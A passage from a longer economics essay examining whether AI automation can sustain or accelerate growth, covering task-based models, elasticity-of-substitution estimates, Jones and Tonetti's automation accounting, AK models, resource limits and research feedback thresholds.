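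The best evidence that returns have held up is strong demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and Understanding AI reports that AI revenue has grown at least as fast as investment. But some of the demand for computing comes from AI developers spending investors' money as well as their own revenue, so it does not fully show what computing is worth to its final users.

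The firms' finances have weakened. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending, and a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI* (2026). The article also reports that the four largest data-centre operators lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. AI shares fell sharply in November, while investors questioned whether AI revenue could justify the spending, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

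Negative cash flow does not by itself mean that returns are low, since a firm pays for a chip at once and earns from it over several years. Falling share prices do not prove it either, since investors may have lowered their profit forecasts or may only want a higher return for the same risk. Competition could also push down the firms' profits while their customers gain, and the firms' earnings would then understate the productivity of AI capital.

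The figures so far come from years when spending was rising quickly and chips were scarce, which tends to keep returns high. Most chips now in use are also too new to have earned back their cost. A clearer test would be whether older chips still earn enough to pay for themselves once supply catches up with demand.

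## Partial automation, where some tasks still need people

The return on the chips now going into data centres depends on what production needs besides computing. An insurer whose AI writes every claim letter for free still has to send someone to inspect a flooded house. Economists describe this with a task model, in which output requires many different tasks and capital gradually takes them over from people.

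Joseph Zeira built a model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones used one in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) to treat AI as the latest form of automation. They argued that tasks AI cannot do might hold growth back, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in production and research.

### How much unlimited automation could add

Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Let X be the amount of work in the tasks that machines take over and Z the amount in all the others. Output Y depends on both:

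Y^(−ρ) = a·X^(−ρ) + b·Z^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b set the importance of each group. The elasticity of substitution σ is now between tasks instead of between capital and labour. The tasks are gross complements, so σ is below 1 and ρ is positive.

In a competitive economy, the machine tasks' share of all costs is s = a·X^(−ρ) / Y^(−ρ). The other tasks' term, b·Z^(−ρ), must then equal (1 − s)·Y^(−ρ). Now suppose that machines do their tasks for nothing and in any quantity. As X grows without limit, X^(−ρ) shrinks to zero, and output rises only to a new level Y′:

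Y′^(−ρ) = b·Z^(−ρ) = (1 − s)·Y^(−ρ)

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output rises by the factor 1/(1 − s). The table gives the new output as a multiple of the old:

| Share of costs that becomes free (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
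| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones says in talks on his paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). That figure assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, and at 0.3 the gain is less than 1%. Cognitive work, meaning anything someone could do remotely on a computer, accounts for perhaps a third of output. Making all of it free would raise output by 50% at a σ of 0.5 but only 19% at 0.3.

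The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay reports a similar result on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). In that example, AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. By the formula, this implies a σ of about 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.5 would double output. The gain in output depends more on the elasticity than on the exact share of work that AI takes over, at least until that share becomes very large.

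The limit is a form of diminishing returns. If machine tasks make up half of all costs and σ is 0.5, doubling machine work adds 33% to output, the next doubling adds 20%, and the two after that add 11% and 6%. Output never reaches twice its starting level. The limit of 1.59 in the Soviet example comes from the same formula, with s at 0.5, σ at 0.4 and workers as the scarce input.

The formula leaves out something important, because it holds the amount of other work constant. If AI writes all the software, programmers can do something else. When all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as everyone else, those tasks grow by the factor 1/(1 − s), and the total gain becomes

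Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.3, free cognitive work would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. The Roman transport calculation measured only this release of resources. A former accountant will not be a good electrician at once, so the gain should start near 19% and move towards 78% as people retrain. Low estimates are therefore better guides to the first few years than to the long run.

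### Measuring seventy years of automation

The 2% for software also covers only the tasks that software does now. Machines have repeatedly taken over new tasks, and in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much American growth this explains. Their latest full text, from March 2026, covers private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, farming to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017.

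In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a worker. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machine gets cheaper. A parcel-packing machine that costs as much as a human packer this year will be cheaper next year and cheaper still in ten years, while the packer would have improved very little.

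There are no statistics on what share of tasks machines do, so the two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at points about a decade apart. For private business, the average rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

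With that rate, they could split the growth in productivity:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for the change in labour's share of income, grew by about 2.3% a year.
2. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them. At a σ of 0.3, this raises their measured productivity by 1/(1 − 0.3) × 1.7%, or about 2.4% a year.
3. The difference, about −0.1%, is the most that can have come from people getting better at their own tasks and from all other improvements together.
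4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must account for all of it. Machines did tasks that made up only 35% of costs, so their productivity has to have grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

The third step relies on the assumption that firms automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard for them.

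In every industry they studied, the gap between machines and people was at least 3 points a year, and in computer manufacturing it was 9.5. They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42%.

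This explains why returns to capital held up through seventy years of heavy investment. Better machines doing the same tasks make those tasks cheap and reduce capital's share of income, but each newly automated task gives capital a new use. In Lewis's model, surplus workers kept returns from falling until they ran out.

The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the gap in private business could have been as small as 0.1 points, and better machines need not explain much growth. The chatbot also listed only tasks that existed in 1950, which leaves out newer human work such as maintaining databases and may exaggerate how much of the economy machines have taken over. The January version of the paper included a warning that this measurement was its weak link. The finding that people did only 19% of tasks in 2023 but earned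 58% of income fits the theory well, but the 19% also comes from ChatGPT.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward from 2020. Research raises the productivity of machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as private business has since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

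In the slower version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster version, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy could do that, so the date marks the point at which the model stops being usable.

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they eventually can, growth explodes in both versions. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their own work. The two economists chose that rate by judgement. In the slower version, the two cases barely differ for 75 years, so evidence from the next few decades might not show which is right.

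The numbers changed considerably during 2026:

| Version | Elasticity between tasks | Lead of machines over people, points a year | Slow version: gain in income per head by 2060 | Fast version: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | at least 5 | 19% | – |
| March | 0.3 | at least 3 | 13% | just under 10% |
| May to July | 0.2 | – | 15% | 13% |

The January figures come from Jones and Tonetti, and the latest growth figures come from slides that Jones showed in May. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical post on the blog Bayesian Investor, gives the elasticity of 0.2 for a later version. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, but growth in the fast version sped up between March and May, so other inputs must have changed too.

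The larger change was the addition, by March, of the fast version, in which explosive growth arrives within 40 years. After a seminar in February, Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, had summarised the paper's message as explosive growth with a 75-year delay. The slow version is a reasonable forecast only if AI is ordinary automation. The fast version has American income per head growing by more than 4% a year from 2020, which did not happen, though a similar acceleration could still start later.

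### Can firms work around a scarce task?

One reason to choose a low elasticity is that studies of the elasticity between capital and labour almost always find values below 1. A survey of these studies suggests an average of 0.3, and two recent studies give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ, because they also reflect firms handing new tasks to machines, while σ measures only how easily one task can substitute for another.

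The other evidence is computers' share of income in American private business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power had grown enormously. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1. But the series dates from 2024, before most of the data-centre boom, and newly automated tasks can push the share up again. If the share rises for several years while the price of computing keeps falling, that would show that AI was moving into new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling price, though it would not prove that σ is high.

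Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that scarce tasks will stay scarce. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, with some tasks always harder than others. In reality, a task that holds up production becomes expensive, and a firm that automates it can profit greatly, so research should move towards the bottlenecks. This is a good objection to the model's structure but a weaker one to its numbers, because the same incentive existed from 1950 to 2023 and the historical rate of automation already includes its effect. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier to aim research at a particular bottleneck.

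Coey also points out that people and machines often do a task together. The model counts better computers as improving only the tasks that computers do, so if AI made nurses better at nursing, growth would be faster than the model predicts. The historical accounts suggest that people barely improved at their own tasks, even with better tools, but this conclusion depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that, improvements of up to 1.1% a year, from people and all other sources, would fit the data.

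Another difficulty is that the model's list of tasks is fixed. Ploughing can pass from an ox to a satellite-guided tractor, and the model treats this as better machinery for the same task, but it cannot represent a firm that stops needing the task. For example, a builder who cannot find electricians to rewire old houses might put up new ones designed for robots to wire. Such changes are rare over a year or two but common over decades, so σ is probably higher in the long run than in short-run data. Also, because all tasks in the model are complements, inventing a new one could easily lower output. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people also invent new goods, and say that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

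Jones uses radiologists as an example of how long human work can last. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them because machines would soon read scans better. According to Jones, there are now more radiologists than before and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of the job. Automating three quarters of a job can raise the wage for the rest, but automating all of it lowers the wage, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers. The last steps of automation can also be slow. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

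### How fast machines take over tasks

Forecasts that depend on what AI can do go out of date quickly. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. As in the calculation for roads, he multiplied a share by a saving: the share of tasks that firms would profitably hand to AI, about 5%, and the average saving on them, about 14%. He took the saving from experiments published in 2023, in which office writers and customer-service staff used the chatbots of the time. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different evidence and got 0.7 points a year.

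Acemoglu's method is still useful, but his inputs fit a chatbot that helps with short pieces of writing. AI agents in 2026 often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI handled 30% of the economy's tasks by cost and saved 40% on them, his calculation would give a 12% gain in ten years, or about 1.1 points a year.

Jones and Tonetti's data have a similar problem. They end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for computers, software, cars and shops. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19% in 2023 to about 12% in 2050. At the 4.2% rate in computer manufacturing, it would fall to about 6%. Software was already speeding up within their data, and Jones notes that an Anthropic model now does better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. The average rate since 1950 is hard to defend as a forecast for work done on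 a computer, though it is more plausible for nursing, building and repair, because robots need to improve more before they can do that work.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that a trend fitted to a century of single-purpose machines is a poor guide to AI systems, which now apply what they learn in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blog expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and it expects world growth of at least 30% by 2040. It bases the 2030 date mainly on its forecast that robots will be able to do general labour at a human level by around the end of the decade.

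The formula shows why robots matter so much to that forecast. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold. At a σ of 0.3, and if all freed workers and equipment moved to other tasks, AI would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that make up 84% of all costs to produce that rise. Making cognitive work free would raise output by at most 78%, or roughly six extra percentage points of growth a year over a decade. That would be extraordinary, but well short of explosive growth. These figures leave out extra investment and faster research, either of which would lower the share that AI needs to take over.

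Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement with Jones is almost entirely about when such robots will arrive. That may be true of these two, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better AI will therefore not settle the argument by itself. Evidence on σ has to come from what firms do with AI. American growth and productivity are still ordinary, which is consistent with either strong weak-link effects or a slow start.

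Jones still expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In his view, inventions such as electricity, antibiotics and the internet may have been needed just to keep US income per head growing at its usual 2% a year. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the software that runs a bank.

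Even if robots could do all human work, some weak links would remain. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. The blog argues that σ stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need people. That holds for labour, but energy and land limit output through the same formula if they are scarce and hard to replace.

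## Full automation, where machines can replace all labour

Tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automation, because extra machines are worth little without extra workers. If machines could do every task, that argument for diminishing returns to capital would no longer apply. Solow's 1956 article includes such a case, in which saving alone makes income per head grow for ever, with no improvement in technology.

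### Solow's exception

In the third of his worked examples, Solow assumed that output is

Y = (a√K + √L)²

where a measures how productive capital is. The elasticity of substitution is 2, so capital replaces labour easily. Dividing by L gives output per worker:

y = (a√k + 1)² = a²·k + 2a√k + 1

The term a²·k is what machines produce without any workers. It grows in proportion to capital, so it never runs into diminishing returns. Putting y into Solow's equation for capital per worker gives

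change in k = s·y − n·k = (s·a² − n)·k + 2sa√k + s

If s·a² exceeds n, every term on the right is always positive, so capital and output per head rise without limit. If s·a² is smaller than n, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the others, and the economy settles into an ordinary steady state. Solow used net output; with gross output and depreciation at rate δ, the condition for unlimited growth becomes s·a² > n + δ.

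The table shows what happens when a is 0.5:

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Marginal product of capital | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 9 | 0.38 | 3 | 33% |
| 100 | 36 | 0.30 | 6 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2,601 | 0.255 | 51 | 2% |

Returns to capital still diminish here, but the marginal product never falls below a² = 0.25. Suppose population is constant and 5% of capital wears out each year. An economy that saves 10% of its output ends up with an income per head of 11.7, and one that saves 15% reaches 55.7. Above a saving rate of 20%, growth never stops. In the standard Solow model, raising the saving rate from 10% to 15% would increase income per head by only 22%.

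Workers in this example become much richer while their share of income almost disappears. This result depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for people. If they were perfect substitutes, extra machines would leave wages unchanged. Wages can even fall if abundant capital leads firms to develop more automation, as Acemoglu (2025) shows in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*.

### Growth from capital alone

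In general, saving can sustain growth if the return to capital has a high enough floor. An elasticity of substitution above 1 guarantees a floor above zero, but the floor may still be too low to cover depreciation and a growing workforce. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the return falls towards zero.

Economists often study the limiting case, in which capital produces everything:

Y = A·K

growth rate of output = s·A − δ

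Here A is output per unit of capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Development planners used the same arithmetic when they assumed that four units of capital always yield one unit of output, but they wrongly applied it to economies in which machines needed operators.

Growth from capital alone can be slow or extremely fast:

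- If A is 0.33, the saving rate 25% and depreciation 5%, output grows by 0.33 × 0.25 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. It doubles every 21 years or so.
- If A is 1, the saving rate 50% and depreciation 10%, output grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years.

Whether full automation produces explosive growth depends heavily on what it costs to replace a worker. Suppose a worker with $450,000 of buildings and equipment produces $150,000 a year, of which $100,000 is wages and $50,000 goes to the owners of the capital, a return of about 11%. A robot that can do the worker's whole job is worth buying if it costs less than $900,000, because $900,000 invested at that return would earn $100,000 a year, the same as the wage.

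When robots are cheaper, firms give each one less equipment. With a capital exponent of one third, they spend half as much on equipment as on robots. At a robot price of $112,500, each robot gets $56,250 of equipment, an eighth of what the worker had. The cube root of an eighth is a half, so the robot produces half as much as the worker, or $75,000 a year. Dividing this by the $168,750 total cost of the robot and its equipment gives an A of 0.44.

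| Price of a robot | Output per dollar of capital (A) | Lasting growth at 25% saving and 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | 0.11 | none |
| $373,000 | 0.20 | none |
| $173,000 | 0.33 | 3% a year |
| $112,500 | 0.44 | 6% a year |
| $33,000 | 1.00 | 20% a year |

These are round numbers for illustration, and they assume that robots last as long as buildings. But they show a wide gap between the price at which firms would buy robots and the price low enough to make growth last. At this saving rate, robots priced between $373,000 and $900,000 would replace workers without starting a takeoff.

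Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages can lead firms to start buying robots even if robots don't get cheaper. If a robot costs $1.8 million and capital still earns 11%, the robot pays for itself once the wage reaches $200,000. At 2% wage growth, that takes 35 years. They conclude that full automation will probably come eventually, as long as machines that can do all work can be built at some price. The argument depends on wages continuing to grow until then, and it doesn't establish a date.

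### Why machines have not replaced labour before

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that capital and labour were complements in the past and will become substitutes. The French economist Thomas Piketty held that capital has long replaced labour easily, so the rich can accumulate without driving down their own returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As hammers become plentiful relative to the hands available to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it, so accumulation lowered the return on capital and raised wages.

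They offer several kinds of evidence:

- Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40%, which would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labour.
- Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller capital share.
- Inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If there were a hundred workers and a thousand equally capable robots, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better.
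- Most direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1.

The direct estimates are the most useful evidence, though they vary widely. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run US elasticity at 0.45 to 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute the high average partly to publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals tend to publish some results more readily than others. After correcting for that and for two problems of method, they get 0.3. The stable capital share is weaker evidence, because an elasticity of exactly 1 would also produce it.

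This is a strong case about the past but a poor guide to the future, because the estimates describe looms, lorries and computers that needed people to run them. The forecast rests on a separate argument, that once robots and computers can do whatever human hands and minds can do, a shortage of workers cannot make additional robots useless. Trammell and Patel add that this does not require every job to disappear, only that buyers regard a machine-made alternative as a reasonable substitute.

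### Better technique and the growth rate

In the standard Solow model, a one-time 10% improvement in technique eventually raises income by 15%, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. In the AK model, the same improvement raises A from 0.33 to 0.363 and permanently raises the growth rate from 3.3% to 4.1%, because machines build machines faster and the larger stock builds still more.

If technique keeps improving, growth therefore accelerates. Let A rise by 2% a year, with a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%. Output grows at the rate at which capital grows plus the rate at which A grows:

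growth rate of output = s·A − δ + 0.02

Growth starts at about 5% a year, reaches 13.5% after 35 years and passes 30% after 70. A rate of technical progress that is ordinary today would be enough to produce explosive growth, but only after decades.

Trammell and Patel use this result as further evidence about the past. Technology in the leading economies has improved for two centuries, yet their growth has stayed roughly steady. If capital could have grown without more labour, each improvement should have raised growth. This argument is probably the best reason to doubt Piketty's account, because it does not depend on estimating an elasticity.

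### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether such an acceleration was under way. He defined a singularity as a time when rapid progress in computing makes economic growth rise sharply, and for his tests he set the threshold at 20% a year. He also simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that became 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too high to fit on his chart. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

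He then looked for six signs of this process in American data up to about 2015:

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since estimates were close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No, TFP grew 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below its 1950s peak |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
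| Capital–output ratio rising ever faster | No, it had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital, such as computers and software, in all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which could reveal gains that statisticians had missed | No |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% once capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in capital's share and found that the United States would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

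The tests are good evidence that the economy of 2015 was not already accelerating. The dates are much less reliable. Nordhaus extrapolated at a constant pace, although growth accelerates in his own model. A trend from before modern AI also doesn't reflect the jump in the elasticity of substitution that Trammell and Patel expect.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose tracker showed ordinary growth and productivity in July 2026, has kept only three of the six tests. It dropped the capital–output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In Solow's example, the ratio at first rises from 0.4 to almost 4 as capital accumulates. In the AK model it equals 1/A, so better machines lower it. Nordhaus counted a fall in the ratio as evidence against a singularity, but the ratio could also fall during one.

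### Land, energy and minerals

An economy without workers would still need space, power and materials. Solow's exception depends both on a high elasticity of substitution and on his leaving out scarce land, because scarce land would bring back diminishing returns.

Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that this share is not clearly rising. If it stays at 5% as capital accumulates, and machines do all the work, output is proportional to K^0.95. Returns still diminish, but so slowly that ten times as much capital lowers them by only 11%. In the 3% growth example, growth from saving alone would eventually stop, but only after capital had grown more than 20,000-fold. Technical progress of 1% a year would eventually produce growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when the capital exponent is one third.

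This result depends mostly on the assumption that resources' share stays at 5%. If resources are hard to replace, their share rises as everything else becomes abundant, and they become a weak link. The formula for partial automation gives the limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed amount of resources that people use no more efficiently, unlimited machines could raise output at most 20-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 3.6-fold. If output grew 30% a year, it would reach the first limit in about eleven years and the second in about five.

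How soon physical limits matter depends on how far people can stretch resources. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth, and that the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in low concentrations. But energy use would match the incoming sunlight in about 33 years if it grew by 30% a year, and in almost three centuries if it grew by 3%.

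Nordhaus argues that resource use per unit of output can fall as fast as production rises. In his example, ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, and a desktop computer now uses about ten trillion times less. But computing is an especially favourable example, since nobody has reduced the energy needed to melt steel or heat a house by anything like that factor. Natural resources are unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting, but they could end it within decades.

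### Machines that become obsolete

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the rapid progress needed to replace workers also destroys the value of existing machines. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, capital has to earn 33% a year. Capital can grow without limit only if returns stay above that rate for ever. Otherwise accumulation stops. Capital might then receive 70 or 80% of income, but growth would no longer come from saving.

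Albrecht, an economist, is right that a rising capital share does not imply unending growth, but his hurdle is less of an obstacle than it looks because it combines two kinds of loss. If 5 of the 30 points are physical wear and 25 are obsolescence, the stock of working machines shrinks by only 5% a year without replacement, because obsolete machines still work. Their price falls because each new dollar buys more machine work, as with data-centre chips. In the AK model, A is then rising quickly, which raises growth. If progress stopped, obsolescence would stop too, and the hurdle would drop to about 8%.

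That reply fails if the value of extra machine work falls faster than its price, which can happen when chips do the same limited set of tasks ever more cheaply. The objection is therefore strongest before full automation, when some tasks still need people. Albrecht leaves open whether progress raises returns faster than it raises the hurdle.

### Saving when returns change

People might also save less as returns fall. Solow found that growth cannot continue without limit if people stop saving once capital is abundant, and that a smaller fall in saving can be enough to end it. In his example with a at 0.5 and 5% depreciation, growth would end if people came to save less than 20% of output. But the return after depreciation in that example never falls below 20%, and Albrecht puts the return savers require at 3 to 5%, so people would have good reason to keep saving.

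A high return could even lead people to save far more than the 25% assumed above. A standard way to model this is to suppose that a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much. Consumption then grows at half the difference between the net return and people's impatience:

growth rate of consumption = (A − δ − impatience) / 2

With A at 0.33, depreciation at 5% and impatience at 4%, consumption grows by 12% a year, which requires people to save just over half their output. Trammell and Korinek show that, in models of this kind, saving cannot fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration from rising A unless people's appetite for more consumption keeps weakening as they get richer.

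Real saving may respond less than this. Solow described the evidence on whether interest rates affect saving as inconclusive. Saving also depends on who owns the machines. People who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, so saving would rise as labour's share of income falls. But if retired people own most of the capital and spend it down, while the young have little wage income to save, investment could fall. This uncertainty about saving is a good reason to distrust precise growth figures, but only weak evidence that growth would stop.

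### Human-made services

Some services are valuable partly because a person provides them, such as concerts, sport or religious ceremonies. Trammell sets out this objection, and his answers to it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose that people's satisfaction depends on the amount of machine-made goods K and human-made services L:

satisfaction = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

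Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so people could live well on machine-made goods alone. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, and the supply of people, L, is fixed at 1. People therefore spend 9% of their income on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even if robots keep building robots, almost everything people still want to buy more of is something only a person can provide.

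This would also slow the growth of consumption. If consumption depends on machines with an exponent of one third and on people with an exponent of two thirds, 40% annual growth in the number of machines raises consumption by only about 12% a year. If machines and people are gross complements in consumption, it remains limited by what people can do, however fast the number of machines grows.

Trammell thinks that human services will delay the fall in labour's share of income without preventing it. He gives several reasons:

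- Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and they may absorb the extra spending.
- People compete through lawsuits, advertising and weapons, where what matters is having more than a rival.
- Consuming human services takes time, which better machine-made entertainment would make more valuable.
- Inventors keep creating new goods.

These are reasonable answers about labour's share, but only the last also supports the case for rapid growth. Bidding up the price of a beach does not create more beaches, and a court still has only one dispute to settle if both sides in a lawsuit hire a thousand times as much legal help.

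Historically, new goods have kept spending from shifting to human services such as singing. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that almost all spending would eventually go to singers, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on songs, because they came to want cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of GDP. This does not prove that the pattern would continue without human labour, since people designed the earlier inventions and worked to make them. Machines would have to invent new goods as well as produce them.

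## AI that does research as well as production

In the examples of full automation, techniques either stayed the same or improved at a rate that the economy did not affect. If machines can also do research, that rate depends on how many machines people build, because part of each year's output can be used to find better techniques. Investment might then sustain growth even where capital alone has diminishing returns.

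### Ideas as a shared input

A sack of fertiliser feeds one field, but every factory can use the formula for making it at the same time. Economists call the sack a rival good and the formula a non-rival one. To double its output, an economy needs twice the land, machinery and labour, but it does not have to rediscover the formula. In the Solow model, doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas, A, as well quadruples it. An economy that could increase all three would have increasing returns, although capital alone has diminishing returns.

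So far, investment has been unable to increase all three, because savings can buy machines but not people. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses this limit to explain the history of growth. Until about 1900, better harvests fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas improved the harvests, so growth gradually sped up. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a few per cent a year. AI workers would restore the link between output and the number of workers, because an economy could buy them with its own output.

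### How much harder new ideas become

The force working against this is that easy discoveries come first. A common way to write it is

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

where R is research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles progress, for instance because they repeat each other's work. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder. A can then grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing:

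growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/φ

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep income growing at the same pace. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for r from the same study. With that value, doubling research effort once eventually raises A by only 25%. Research has diminishing returns too, and a single increase in effort raises the level of A but not its long-run growth rate.

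China's history fits the theory poorly. Its population grew elevenfold between 980 and 1840. If research effort had grown in proportion and r had been 0.32, technique would eventually have improved 2.2-fold, but it improved by only about 5%, according to the rough calculation in the section on irrigation. An estimate from modern laboratories may not apply to rice farmers, most of whom had neither the time nor the means to experiment. But if most people cannot experiment, a larger population does not automatically produce more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that institutions may matter more than their model allows.

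### The threshold of 0.68

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI can do all work, including research, so that output is

Y = A·K^d

Here K includes everything investment can add, from buildings to AI workers. The exponent d is 1 in the AK model and less than 1 if production also needs land or energy in fixed supply. The economy spends a constant share of output on research and another constant share on capital.

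Suppose that output rises by 1%. Spending on capital and on research both rise by 1%. The extra capital eventually adds d% to output and the extra research 0.32%. If d is 0.8, the first 1% has come back as 1.12%, which pays for a larger increase in the next round. Growth therefore speeds up whenever

r + d > 1

With r at 0.32, growth accelerates only if d is above 0.68. It can accelerate even when capital has clearly diminishing returns and research has even steeper ones. If machines did all research but people still did the rest of the work, d would be about one third and the sum of d and r only 0.65, too low for growth to accelerate.

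The threshold determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. Ignoring depreciation, growth in the model is eventually proportional to output raised to the power 1 − 1/(r + d):

| d | r + d | Rise in the growth rate when output grows tenfold | Years for growth to go from 10% to 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1.00 | none | never |
| 0.70 | 1.02 | 5% | 340 |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | 28% | 62 |
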